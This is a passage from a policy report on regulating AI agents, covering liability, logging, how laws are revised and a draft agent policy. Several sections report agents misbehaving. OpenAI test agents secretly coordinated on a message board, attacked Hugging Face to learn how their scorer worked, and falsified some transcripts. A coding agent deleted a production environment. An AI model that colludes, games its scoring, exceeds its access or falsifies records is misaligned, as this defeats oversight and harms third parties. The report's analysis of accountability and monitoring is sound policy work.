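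Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The law firm act legal notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's best-known incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

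### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

That incident, in July 2026, is the clearest case so far of agents acting together to do something none of them was instructed to do. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another. Some found a way to communicate, and many of those then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

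Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during its main phase, more than 90% quickly joined in.

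Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to make the test's automated scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined partly because the results would help the other agents on the board, and some accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks in order to produce information for the group.

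In Hammond and colleagues' terms this was collusion, even though no market was involved. The group also reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Testing only one agent would have missed both the cooperation and the extra capability that came with it.

The researchers spent only six days on site, looked mainly at 7–13 July, and did not check OpenAI's own report on the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they took no payment and state that they disclosed every removal important to their conclusions.

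California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and created a public nuisance. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

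California also alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on any of the claims. California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Even if a court counted each of the 700 agents as a violation, each defendant would owe only $1.75 million. The state has also asked for court orders to change OpenAI's conduct and for any profits the company made unlawfully, which could cost it far more.

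The case will test whether a company should foresee what its agents do as a group, a question AB 316 leaves to the courts. It will show much less about how to divide responsibility among companies, because OpenAI ran all the agents. OpenAI could also give the investigators more than a thousand complete transcripts. If 700 companies had each run one agent, the investigators would have needed records from all of them, and each company could have blamed the others.

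### Identifying agents and recording what they pass on

Better records would make it easier to divide responsibility between companies. Alan Chan and colleagues argued in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that agents need shared technical systems outside the agents, much as secure websites rely on a common protocol. Some would link an agent's actions to a person or company, while others would shape how agents deal with one another or help people detect and undo harm.

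An identifier shows which agent acted and who answers for it. A delegation record shows what that person or company allowed the agent to do, and whether the agent could pass the work on. A shared log records what each agent received and produced whenever work or information changed hands. Srinivasan wants regulators to make such logs compulsory for every handoff between agents. For the motors, the log might look like this:

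| Time | Acting system | Who answers for it | Received | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Forecasting tool | Forecasting company | Customer orders, some of them repeated | Forecast of 40,000 motors a month |
| 02:11 | Purchasing agent | Manufacturer | Forecast | Request for a price |
| 02:12 | Sales agent | Supplier | Request | Offer of €27 for twelve months, no cancellation |
| 02:13 | Purchasing agent | Manufacturer | Offer | Acceptance of 480,000 motors |

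A judge could see from the first line of the log that the error began with the forecast. But the forecasting tool is not an agent, so a rule that covered only handoffs between agents would not have required that line. The log also doesn't record why the purchasing agent accepted a full year. It is evidence of who did what, but a court would still have to decide who should have acted differently.

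The delegation record could have prevented the loss. If it had capped the total at €150,000 and the supplier's software had checked the cap, the sales agent could not have closed the deal. If the supplier had ignored the cap, the manufacturer would have had a much better argument for escaping the contract.

Parts of this system already exist, but there is no legal duty to use them. NIST's principles call for traceable identities and records that an agent cannot alter, and China is introducing digital IDs for agents. Srinivasan notes that OpenTelemetry, a project that develops common formats for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording an agent's actions and tool use.

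Without a legal duty to keep records, a company that fears a lawsuit has some reason to keep poor ones. The Product Liability Directive only partly removes that incentive, because a court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but an agent that buys motors is not a high-risk system.

Privacy is the most serious objection to identifiers and logs. If a consumer's agent used the same identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records and track that person across the internet. Logs may also contain medical details, or the highest price a firm is willing to pay. An identifier could work like a car's number plate, which anyone can read but only an authority can match to an owner. An agent could also use a different identifier with each shop. Each company could keep its own log and give the others only a digital fingerprint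 of each entry, which would reveal later changes but not the contents. A court could then order disclosure of the few relevant entries. These measures reduce the risk, but whoever holds the list of owners would still have sensitive information, which a government could misuse.

If an order involves ten handoffs and the record of each takes five kilobytes, a million orders produce about 50 gigabytes of records, which a company can store for a few euros a month. Making different companies' systems produce compatible records, protecting those records and having someone read them costs much more. Small firms could rely on the platforms that supply their agents for this work, and a law could exempt cheap, reversible actions such as looking up a price.

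Dishonest operators will not identify their agents properly, and anyone can run a downloaded model without an identifier. Businesses could refuse to sign contracts with unidentified agents or accept payments from them, which would protect ordinary trade but not stop a break-in. Investigators also cannot rely on records that the agents can access. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

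Even a perfect log from each petrol station would show only a series of lawful price changes, because the stations' software could react to publicly visible prices without exchanging messages or delegating work. To find the harm, an authority would have to compare margins across whole markets, as Assad and colleagues did. It would also need the power to act on the result even if no single company had broken a rule.

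## How quickly binding law can be revised

If an authority found that pricing software had raised margins across a whole market without anyone breaking a rule, the rules would have to change, and a new statute can take years. Legislators can shorten the wait by writing into a law ways to revise it.

### Ways to change a law without rewriting it

A legislature can put the details most likely to become outdated in an annex, a list at the back of the law, and let another body amend it. In the EU, the Commission usually does this by delegated act. A law can also expire on a set date, provide for trials, change when a stated event occurs, or require someone to review it.

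| Device | Who acts | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendable annex | The body that the law names | Whatever the law requires for adding or removing an entry | The new problem fits none of the annex's headings |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council of national ministers objects | Grounds that meet the conditions in the law | The Commission doesn't use the power |
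| Review clause | A regulator or ministry reports, and usually the legislature decides | Data on how the law has worked | The report is late, or nobody acts on it |
| Expiry date | The legislature, which must renew the law to keep it | Whatever persuades a majority | Legislators renew it out of habit, or let it lapse because they can't agree |
| Supervised trial | A regulator and the firms that take part | Results, ideally compared with firms outside the trial | Only careful firms volunteer |
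| Stated event | Whoever has to confirm that the event has happened | Proof of the event, such as an accident or a published standard | The event is vague, or confirmation comes late |

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that laws with expiry dates suit newly recognised risks, because legislators must decide again once they know more. Expiry dates can fail when legislators keep renewing a law or let it lapse because they cannot agree on new terms. The US Congress did both with several temporary surveillance powers created after the 2001 terrorist attacks, renewing them repeatedly and then letting them lapse in March 2020.

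Experimental legislation combines an expiry date with a trial. A government could require spending caps on purchasing agents in one region for two years, compare losses there with losses elsewhere, and then extend the rule or drop it. The comparison would be difficult because agents trade across regional borders, and losses as large as the fan manufacturer's may be too rare for two years of data to show a difference.

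### A rule that changed as planned

American governments have promised to revisit old rules since at least the 1970s, but have seldom done it well. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 federal initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation. They found only five that had both committed in advance to re-evaluate a policy and gathered new evidence for the re-evaluation, a combination they call planned adaptation.

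Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept these promises. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects, while others studied the effects but did not change the rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of reports on its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the reports to adjust a rule.

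The most developed of the five programmes sets limits on particulate matter, the fine particles in polluted air. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind its air quality limits every five years, starting in 1980. EPA staff summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside scientists check the summary. Officials then decide whether to change the limit. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews.

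By 2010 the EPA had revised the particulate standard three times. It began by targeting visible smoke. Studies then linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, so the agency moved to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5. If reviewers had considered only whether the original limit was too high or too low, they might have missed that the EPA was measuring the wrong particles.

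The EPA often missed its five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after a court ordered them. But the fixed deadline helped, because it gave people grounds to sue.

Five years is a long time for AI agents, and aviation offers a faster model. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every American civil aviation accident without waiting for a scheduled review. It recommends changes but does not regulate airlines or aircraft makers. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the Board's advice. According to McCray and colleagues, the responsible authorities had adopted more than 80% of the Board's recommendations across all forms of transport.

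No such body exists for agents. The outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face worked at OpenAI's offices with its cooperation, and a less willing company could have turned them away.

### What the AI Act allows, and what the EU has used

The EU AI Act contains several of these devices. Article 7 lets the Commission add to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, by delegated act. A new use must belong to one of the annex's eight existing areas, such as employment or law enforcement. It must also pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed.

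The Commission could therefore add another kind of recruitment software, but not the agent that bought 480,000 motors. Ordinary purchasing is not one of the eight areas, and a manufacturer's financial loss is not a risk to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. Only Parliament and the Council can add an area, and the Commission has until August 2028 to report on whether they should.

After the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission needed six months to consult and draft, adding a use would take nine to twelve months in total.

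Article 112 requires the Commission to check every year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need to change. The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. For this review, the Commission consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies and others, and analysed 3,791 reported AI incidents. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws that the Commission considered sufficient, and about 30% needed closer study.

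The Commission proposed no change to Annex III. It decided to monitor several kinds of AI, including companion chatbots and debt-collection systems, but the report does not discuss agents. One reason may be that the incident data ended in May 2025, a year before publication. It therefore missed an incident in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent deleted a production environment.

Many member states told the Commission it was too early to amend the list because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. That is reasonable, but it means postponing the rules also postpones the evidence for improving them. The Commission expects regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test AI under official supervision, to supply some of this evidence. Member states now have until August 2027 to set up the sandboxes, a year later than planned.

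The review did find one gap in the Act, which did not ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. EU lawmakers added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, as part of a wider package of amendments. That package was already under negotiation when the report appeared, so the review may have confirmed the need for a ban more than it prompted one.

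Article 51 also lets the Commission change, by delegated act, the Act's compute threshold for models presumed to pose systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported an update. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

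By the following April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, even though tens of models were expected to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The July 2026 amendments left the threshold unchanged. The Commission had the legal power to change it, expert support and pressure from two large governments, so slow legislative procedure does not explain why it did not act.

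The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI should be easier to update because it is not part of the Act. The AI Office can organise a revision as new standards emerge, without a vote in Parliament. But developers choose whether to sign, so a stricter version might lose signatories. The code also has limited legal weight. According to the recitals, which explain the purpose of the July amendments, it does not create a presumption that signatories comply with the Act, although people often describe it that way. Developers may still rely on the code to show compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

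By July 2026, the Commission had used none of its powers in Articles 7, 51 and 112 except the yearly review, which it carried out late.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU made its largest revision to the AI Act through ordinary legislation. Most high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that explain how to meet them were not ready. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the requirements.

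The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal published on 19 November 2025, would have given companies with systems listed in Annex III six months to comply once the Commission confirmed that enough standards and other support were available. The requirements would have applied by 2 December 2027 even without that confirmation.

Parliament voted on its amendments in March 2026. Parliament and the national ministers adopted the final text in June, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The text became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

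Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of the Commission's trigger. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

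Fixed dates are easier to plan for than the Commission's proposal, under which a company might have had only six months' notice, beginning when the Commission decided. But the standards may still not be ready by a fixed date. If they are late again, lawmakers will have to choose between postponing the requirements again and letting them take effect when few companies know how to meet them.

The delay also exempts more systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that first sells a recruitment agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Most agents change often, so many may lose the exemption quickly, but it will be hard to decide which changes are significant.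 Replacing the underlying language model may well qualify, while connecting a new tool might not, even if it lets the agent do far more.

For agents, the Omnibus mostly delayed the rules. It left the high-risk list and the oversight requirements largely unchanged, so it did not resolve the problems that Gardhouse and colleagues identified. It comes close to what McCray and colleagues call changing without learning. The case for postponement was still good, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what compliance meant, and some countries had no authority ready to check it.

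Other parts of the Omnibus did respond to experience, including the ban on sexual deepfakes. A supplier of models or tools and the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing what information the supplier will give the provider, and the Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. The fines could help with agents, whose providers often depend on other companies' tools. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office clearer powers to inspect and fine the companies it supervises.

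Some changes reduced what companies have to do. The original Act required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to support that understanding. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which may take some AI in machines and other products out of the high-risk class.

The Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, under the heading "Emerging AI technologies" in a new annex of codes. Outside assessors use these codes to state which kinds of AI they are competent to check, and the Commission can update the codes by delegated act. The entry may help a provider find a suitable assessor, but it places no new duty on anyone who builds or uses an agent.

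### Colorado and California

In May 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI, with duties due to start in February 2026. The legislature postponed them to June 2026, then replaced the law before they took effect. It needed no special mechanism to do this because it meets every year and can rewrite any statute. However, it had no evidence of how the original duties worked in practice, and companies that had prepared for them had to start again.

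California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Only the legislature can adopt a recommendation. New California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change recommended in January 2027 would probably not apply until January 2028 at the earliest. If the computing used for the largest models keeps doubling every six months, it will quadruple over that year.

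### Comparing the speeds

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares 18 outside frameworks with its own list of AI risks and concludes that the major regulations predate the common use of AI agents. NIST published its general AI framework in January 2023 and its profile for generative AI in July 2024, and the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

The table sets the pace of AI products beside that of different kinds of policy.

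| Development | Start and end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From one Claude Opus model to the next | May, August and November 2025 | About 3 months each |
| 24 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined appear or gain major agent features | 2024 and 2025 | Up to 24 months |
| Singapore revises its guidance on agents | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| EU guidelines on banned AI practices, after the Act entered into force | August 2024 to February 2025 | 6 months |
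| NIST's principles on agent identity, after its concept paper | February to October 2026 | 8 months |
| The Digital Omnibus, from proposal to law | November 2025 to July 2026 | 8 months |
| NIST adds a generative AI profile to its general framework | January 2023 to July 2024 | 18 months |
| EU draft guidelines on high-risk AI, after the Act entered into force | August 2024 to May 2026 | 21 months |
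| Colorado replaces its AI law | May 2024 to 2026 | About 2 years |
| The EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | April 2021 to August 2024 | 40 months |
| The EU AI Act, from proposal to the first high-risk duties | April 2021 to December 2027 | 80 months |

Revising binding law sometimes takes no longer than writing guidance. The EU passed the Omnibus in the same eight months that NIST took to turn a concept paper into ten voluntary principles. But the Omnibus had an unusually firm deadline, and moving a date takes less research than deciding how people should oversee an agent. The draft guidelines on high-risk AI took much longer because the Commission had to work out how general wording applies to many different products.

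The table also helps explain why the high-risk duties are so late. The EU took 40 months to agree on the Act, and another 40 will have passed before the first of those duties apply. Faster voting would have shortened only the first period. To shorten the second, the EU would have needed to start work on standards and set up national authorities earlier.

Most new models do not require a change in the law, so comparing new models with new laws can make the problem look worse than it is. A rule that names a testing method may need an update when the next model makes that test too easy, but a duty to get a manager's approval for large orders and the 1999 definition of an electronic agent do not.

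A delegated act could be fast enough for some details. If the Commission completed the procedure nine months after noticing a problem, three Claude Opus models might appear before the change applied, at the pace of 2025. That delay would be acceptable for a gradual problem, such as a threshold that covers more models every month, but too long for a weakness that criminals had begun to exploit. To deal with that kind of weakness, an authority would need existing powers, such as the power to order a product off the market.

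### What frequent revision costs

McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would rather have a poor rule than one that keeps changing and upsets their plans. Regulators also worry about changing rules, because it is harder to make a firm obey a rule that may soon be relaxed. Some officials told the researchers that their agencies lacked the resources to re-examine old rules while still writing new ones.

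The Omnibus strengthens this objection. A company that hired staff and paid for legal advice to meet the August 2026 deadline spent the money more than a year early. Companies that hadn't prepared lost nothing by waiting, so more of them may wait next time.

Supporters of planned revision can reply that this harm came from a late and unexpected change. If a law says that a threshold will be reviewed every second January and that any change will apply a year later, a company can budget for it. A rule that nobody updates is not very predictable either, because regulators may stop enforcing it or stretch its meaning to fit new products.

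The second objection is that each revision gives companies another chance to weaken a rule. France and Germany's position on the compute threshold is a mild example, since they wanted to help local firms. But independent experts also thought the threshold was out of date, so a change can be sensible even if some of its supporters stand to gain from it. McCray and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups may fear repeated reviews because companies can better afford to contest the same rule each time.

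The five programmes dealt with this partly by separating the people who assess the evidence from those who decide how to respond. Outside scientists check the EPA's research summary before officials consider a new limit, and crash investigators do not write the aviation rules. An independent panel could publish its view of which models are dangerous before the Commission proposed a number for the EU's compute threshold. Governments could still lobby over the number, but they would have to explain why they disagreed with the panel.

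Narrow revisions may also attract less bargaining than broad ones. The Omnibus began mainly as a response to problems in implementing the Act, but ended up covering sexual deepfakes, staff training, machinery and the powers of the AI Office. A delegated act changing one threshold would give lobbyists much less to bargain over.

Easier revision can move decisions away from elected representatives. Voters do not choose the Commission directly, yet a delegated act can decide which companies must follow some of the Act's strictest rules. But under EU law, the Commission may change only non-essential parts of a law, Parliament or the Council can block any delegated act, and either can withdraw the power. The power lasts five years at a time, but it renews automatically unless either objects.

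These limits do have an effect, but Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject a delegated act, not amend it. Members with hundreds of other matters to consider may also let a technical change through without reading it closely.

Stronger democratic control usually makes revision slower. Elected lawmakers fixed the eight areas in Annex III, so the Commission cannot extend the high-risk rules to all purchasing software on its own. Nobody can add such software quickly, even if losses like the fan manufacturer's become common. California leaves even more to its legislature, since the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. A legislature could reduce the delay by committing to vote on each recommendation within a fixed number of months.

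## What a lasting policy on agents would need to say

A policy needs fewer amendments if its main text leaves out details that date quickly. The draft policy set out here has a main text of eight clauses, which should rarely change, and a separate schedule of thresholds, protocols, tests and approved methods. Every entry in the schedule expires unless someone renews it.

### Scope, responsibility and permissions

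> This policy applies to software that chooses an action and can then spend money, make a commitment, change or delete records, control equipment, or send information to anyone except its user. It applies even if a person must approve the action first.

The wording doesn't mention agents, models or autonomy, so a new technique would not make it obsolete. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* supports this focus on what software can do, concluding from the incidents of 2026 that the risk depends on a system's credentials, tools and network access as well as its model. The policy's second sentence stops a company from escaping the policy by adding a purely formal approval step.

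An inspector would check whether a product is covered by asking for a list of its tools and accounts. Software that can run code or use a browser would count as able to do anything its accounts allow. The wording is broad enough to cover a smart thermostat, which controls equipment, and a spam filter, which deletes messages. The schedule therefore has to exempt harmless products, but a careless exemption could include dangerous ones.

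> **Responsibility.** The deployer must name a person with the power to stop the software. The deployer is responsible for everything the software does, including tasks it passes to other software. If a consumer uses the software, its provider has these duties.

This clause should last because it applies to people and firms, which the law can already hold to account. An inspector could pick an action at random and ask the deployer who answers for it. The inspector could also stop an agent that supervises others and see whether they stop too. Reid and colleagues warn that the supervised agents may keep running with nobody in charge.

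The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends named owners for five separate decisions, including who grants an agent its authority and who accepts the risk. That may suit a bank, but a small firm would name the same person for all five. Naming only one person creates the risk that an employee takes the blame for managers who refused to pay for proper controls, so the clause keeps the deployer answerable as well. It also leaves liability law to divide a loss between several companies.

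> The deployer must limit the software's permissions to the tools, data and spending its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The software may not pass on authority it does not have. Controls outside the model must enforce these limits.

Security engineers have relied on the principle in the first sentence for decades. The second sentence covers delegation. Under a World Economic Forum rule, an agent working for another agent has only the permissions that both of them hold. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend €150,000 and read supplier contracts, and it brings in a negotiating agent that may spend €1 million but not read contracts. On this job, the negotiating agent may spend only €150,000 and still may not read contracts. Without such a rule, an agent that cannot make payments could get around that limit by delegating to one that can. A tester can check the limits by attempting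 a forbidden action and seeing whether the controls block it.

The word "task" is the weak point, because a firm could describe an agent's task as "run procurement" and allow it to do almost anything. An honest description may also prove too narrow. Fu Xinhua, a legal scholar quoted in *从管模型到管行为* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, points out that new data keeps entering an agent's work and shaping its next steps. Nobody can therefore say at the start exactly which data the task will need.

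### Approval and oversight

> **Approval.** A person must approve an action in advance if it has significant effects that are hard to undo, or if it exceeds a limit in the schedule. Related actions count as one action.

This clause does not depend on the technology, because an order with no right to cancel is hard to undo whether a clerk, a 1990s program or a language model placed it. Its last sentence prevents an agent from splitting one large order into 20 small ones. An auditor could compare the list of significant actions with the list of approvals.

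Sometimes, though, waiting for approval does more harm than acting. An agent that detects an intruder copying a customer database should cut the connection within seconds, even if that interrupts sales for an hour. The schedule could list such defensive actions, so that a person approves each type in advance instead of each individual action.

> Oversight. The deployer must show, through regular tests, that the people who oversee the software notice serious errors and stop them in time.

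This rule requires human oversight to be effective, while many others only require a person to be present. That requirement should matter for as long as people oversee software. The obvious test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving reviewers plenty of time to examine some past cases, then comparing the results with what they catch under a normal workload.

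A heavy workload may explain a poor result. A reviewer who handles 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even with no breaks. Reid and colleagues would set a maximum load, and a firm that exceeded it would have to slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

Small tests give only rough estimates. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so a regulator should not rank firms on one such test. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Kolt (2026) raises the more basic concern that monitoring may not work for agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. If a firm's reviewers can't pass a fair test, the clause requires the firm to slow the agent down or give it less to do.

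### Records, reassessment and reporting

A lasting policy would need to require deployers to record, for every action with significant effects, which software took it, for what task, on what information and under whose authority. It would also need to require that the software cannot alter the record.

The clause specifies what a record must prove and leaves the file format to the schedule. Someone outside the team could test the records by choosing an old action and trying to reconstruct what happened. Firms have their own reasons to comply. Chinese lawyers warn in Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* that a company may lose a dispute if it cannot prove where an action came from or who authorised it.

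Poor identification can also make restrictions broader than necessary. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. That case concerned human users, but a regulator that could not tell one company's agents from another's might also have to stop them all.

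Even complete records may not identify a culprit, because sometimes no single step was decisive.

> The deployer must reassess the software before any significant change to its model, tools, data access or autonomy, or to the agents it works with.

A duty to reassess an agent whenever it changes keeps the assessment current, whereas an annual review could miss a dozen updates. The World Economic Forum wants companies to keep each agent's authorisation in a form that software can read. An auditor could then compare an agent's current settings with those the company last assessed.

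The comparison would miss an agent whose behaviour drifts while its settings stay the same, as well as unannounced changes that another company makes to its own agents. The schedule should therefore also set a maximum time between assessments. It should specify the test methods too, because better ones will probably replace many of those used now. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, find many existing methods ill-suited to systems that act over time and pursue open-ended goals.

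> The deployer must report serious harm, or a near miss, that its software may have helped cause, even if the software worked as designed and there were other causes. The authority may demand records from everyone involved.

The word "contributed" means nobody has to find a single cause before reporting. An authority could look for missing reports by checking complaints, insurance claims and what other firms said about the same event.

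Companies may not report problems for fear of being sued. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga's *Agile AI governance* recommends a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who disclose problems early. A company that reports promptly could reasonably be spared some penalties, but it should still have to compensate the people it harmed. A safe harbour also can't reveal harm that no company notices, such as the higher petrol prices in Germany.

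### The schedule

Every entry must have an owner, a review date, a list of events that trigger an earlier review, and an expiry date. The owner must publish its reasons for any change, and must do so before weakening an entry. If an entry expires, the clause it supports still applies.

A schedule attached to a statute might start like this, with invented figures and dates:

| Entry | Owner | Next review | Reasons to review sooner | Expiry |
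|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval limit of €50,000, for firms that have not set their own | Business ministry | January 2028 | Several large losses from orders below the limit | January 2029 |
| Accepted protocols for identity and delegation | Standards body | July 2027 | A security flaw or a major new version | January 2028 |
| Tests of agents working together | Public testing institute | July 2027 | An incident that the tests failed to predict | January 2028 |
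| Methods for testing reviewers | Workplace regulator | January 2028 | Reviewers learn to recognise planted errors | January 2029 |
| Exempt products, such as thermostats and spam filters | Business ministry | January 2028 | An exempt product causes serious harm | January 2029 |

If the ministry missed its deadline and let the approval limit lapse, firms would still need a person's approval for significant actions that are hard to undo, but they would have to work out for themselves what "significant" means. The policy would be less precise but would not have a gap. By contrast, a product would lose its exemption on the expiry date, so thermostat manufacturers would have good reason to remind the ministry about its review.

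The owner has to explain every change because it isn't always obvious which ones weaken an entry. Raising a €50,000 limit to €60,000 after 20% inflation looks like a relaxation but leaves the limit's real value the same. An owner may tighten an entry first and explain afterwards, which helps when criminals have started to exploit a flaw. An owner could still renew entries without reading them, but a legislature could reduce that risk by requiring new evidence for each renewal.

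Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga would go further and let safeguards adapt as a system's behaviour changes. A firm could do that within the limits of the schedule, for example by automatically cutting an agent's budget after an unusual order. Letting software raise the budget again would be riskier, since nobody would have to justify the increase.

### Three test cases

In the first case, the fan manufacturer's employees use a chatbot of the kind common in 2023, which answers in text and has no tools. It can't spend money, change records or write to anyone else, so none of the clauses apply. If an employee connects it to the company's email account, the policy covers it from that day without amendment.

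The answer is less satisfactory if a clerk copies the chatbot's suggested orders into the purchasing system without reading them. The chatbot still takes no action, so the policy doesn't cover it, although the result is much the same as giving it the company's account. The draft also leaves harmful advice to general law.

The answer is clearer for the order of 480,000 motors. The manufacturer should have set a total spending limit, and one of its managers would have had to approve a commitment of nearly €13 million with no right to cancel. The supplier's agent was also making a large commitment, to deliver motors for a year, so a manager there would have had to approve the deal too before it took effect.

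The draft does not settle whether the contract would bind the manufacturer if its agent accepted without approval. A statute could let the manufacturer cancel, but then a dishonest buyer might skip the approval on purpose so that it could cancel any deal that went badly. It would be safer to allow cancellation only if the supplier knew, or could easily have checked, that nobody had approved the order. The forecasting tool is probably outside the draft's scope because it sends its forecasts only to its own customer, even though its fault started the trouble. The manufacturer's records would at least show the forecast.

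For the third case, suppose a software company runs a thousand agents that find and fix faults in its products. The company is responsible for all of them, including any agents they start, and must keep them off the internet unless the work requires it. If the agents set up their own message board, as OpenAI's did, their connections have changed, so the company must stop the agents and reassess them.

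But somebody first has to notice the message board. The opinion article *Africa's AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents* proposes an "authority map" for each agent that includes how long the agent may run without human review. Such a time limit would stop the agents even if nobody had noticed anything wrong.

The oversight clause is also clear here, but expensive to follow. If each agent requests approval once an hour and a careful review takes two minutes, the company needs 34 reviewers at work at all times. Otherwise it has to slow the agents down or design the work so that they need approval less often.

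It is much less clear how much testing would be enough. A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, before counting larger groups, so nobody can test every combination. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents in a closed environment and adding more gradually. The draft can require that approach, but it can't define when the company has tested enough.

The draft fails most clearly if the thousand agents belong to a thousand different owners. Each agent might manage a household's electricity and start charging a car as soon as the price falls. At 7 kilowatts a car, demand would jump by 7 megawatts, which could overload a local network. Every agent would have acted within its permissions, and no single action would have been significant. The draft would require the agents' providers to report the resulting power cut, but nothing in it would have prevented the cut. The network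 operator could prevent it by limiting how fast total demand may rise, but the open internet may have no equivalent operator.

### What other proposals would change

The closest published proposal is the World Economic Forum's. It also has two parts: company-wide guidelines on delegating work to agents, and an authorisation record for each use of an agent. The record covers the agent's purpose, setting, authority, controls, test results, incidents and sign-offs. A company that changes an agent's tools or authority has to update the record and approve the agent again.

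The Forum and the draft disagree about human approval. The Forum accepts that, when agents take very many actions, fixed software rules can replace some human checks. Software doesn't get tired, and it can block a forbidden payment instantly. But a fixed rule catches only what its author foresaw. The disastrous order for motors, for example, complied with the manufacturer's price limit. It makes more sense to let software refuse whatever is plainly forbidden and leave large, irreversible decisions to a person.

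The Forum's model also lets the company's own risk managers decide whether an agent has earned more authority, without requiring any outsider to agree. That is reasonable when the company would bear any loss, but less so when customers or neighbours would.

Landry Signé and Karla Yee Amezaga wrote *Shaping global governance of AI agents* for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. According to 虎嗅网, they want governance to focus on what a system did, why it was allowed to do it and who is responsible. The draft's clauses on records, permissions and responsibility have the same aim. However, Signé and Yee Amezaga also want redress for people harmed by agents, and they emphasize groups that are affected by agents without using them.

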